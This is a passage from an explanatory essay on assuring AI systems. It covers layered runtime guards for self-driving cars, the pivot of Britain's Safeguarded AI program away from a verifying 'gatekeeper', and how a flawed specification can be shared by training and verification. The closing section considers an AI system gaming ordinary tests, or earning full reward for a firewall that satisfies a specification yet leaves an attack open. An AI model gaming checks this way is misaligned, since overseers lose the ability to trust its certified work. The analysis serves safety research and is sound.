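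They therefore recommend guards that have their own, simpler models. Automatic emergency braking can work with a radar and the laws of vehicle motion in a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, was a guard of roughly this kind.

A guard this crude can cause a rear-end collision by braking too hard or for no reason. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add another layer. Suppose the car's main system misclassifies an obstruction as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car violently at the last moment. A middle layer with a different learned model might detect an unidentified object earlier and change lanes.

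The middle layer's benefit depends on how much its model differs from the main system's. Suppose the main system makes such a mistake once in 1,000 hours, the middle layer corrects 90% of these mistakes, and the brake fails in 1% of the remaining cases. The car then has one collision per million hours. If the middle layer learned from the same recordings and also classifies the object as a box, it corrects none of the mistakes, and the car has one collision per 100,000 hours. The brake still works in most cases because its radar detects the object however the learned models classify it. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that showing that diversity helps in a particular case, or estimating by how much, is difficult.

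For the longer term, they suggest perception systems that use the world model to predict what the sensors will record. A large prediction error would trigger slower, more deliberate reasoning or a switch to another model. This would build something like a runtime monitor into perception.

Their approach suits hazards that a simple model can describe, but an AI system that manages a company's accounts has no obvious equivalent of a radar. They also wrote in 2024 that language models have no model of the world. The theorem that generally capable agents must have learned a world model makes that claim doubtful for today's best systems, but a model hidden in a network is no easier to assure.

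### Why Britain's program changed direction

A government-funded program could settle part of the dispute by demonstration. Nora Ammann, its director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that leading AI systems could do economically valuable work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a component that blocks anything it can't verify.

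In November 2025, the program stopped looking for a team to develop specialized AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon. Other parts of the new plan have different causes.

| Change | Reason given | Connection to world models |
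|---|---|---|
| £18 million moves from training specialized AI to building tools for models, specifications and proofs | AI progressed faster than expected | None |
| Making society more resilient replaces the push for a gatekeeper | Timely international agreement became less likely | None |
| Applications start with cybersecurity | Urgent threats and faster feedback | Indirect, since software needs a smaller model of the physical world |

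Critics can't fairly treat this as an admission that world modeling failed, but defenders can't yet cite the program as evidence that it works. Ammann's May 2026 thesis sets out aims, with the demonstrations still to be produced before the program ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The HACMS helicopter had already shown that verified software can resist attackers, so the firewall would mainly test whether AI makes such work faster and cheaper, and would not test a model of human behavior.

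In the thesis, Ammann also comes close to conceding Hatfield-Dodds's main point. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people audit these by finding hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. She also lists showing that a proof belongs to the system in question, and not to another, as an open challenge. Critics had raised this as a practical obstacle. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would still catch contradictions, but a consistent model of an epidemic can be wrong about how the disease spreads.

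### Whether training shares the error

Most of this dispute is about the proof alone. Hatfield-Dodds questions whether the world model is accurate, and Gumbau Mezquita questions whether a verifier can exist. Neither asks whether training would catch what the verifier misses.

Dalrymple and colleagues do mention that the failure rates of redundant components can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Their examples are a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor and a group of AI models that screens for malicious inputs. They don't apply the condition to a proof and a training run that use the same world model. Bloomfield and Rushby come closest to doing so, since they want each layer to have a different model and warn that the benefit is hard to measure. But their layers all operate while the car is driving, and they don't discuss a simulator that both trains the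 main system and supplies the guard's model.

The British program could increase the overlap. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their next models on tasks such as verifying a firewall. A small, trusted proof checker would provide the feedback. The checker would be much harder for an AI system to game than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

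This is an advantage when the specification is right. But if the specification omits one kind of attack, an AI system trained to satisfy it receives full reward for a firewall that lets this attack through, and a verifier using the same specification then certifies the firewall. The better the system has learned to meet the specification, the less anyone learns from the certificate. Developers could reduce the problem by having a separate team write the specification for the final check, or by hiring attackers who have seen neither version, as long as these people don't all get their list of possible attacks from the same source.
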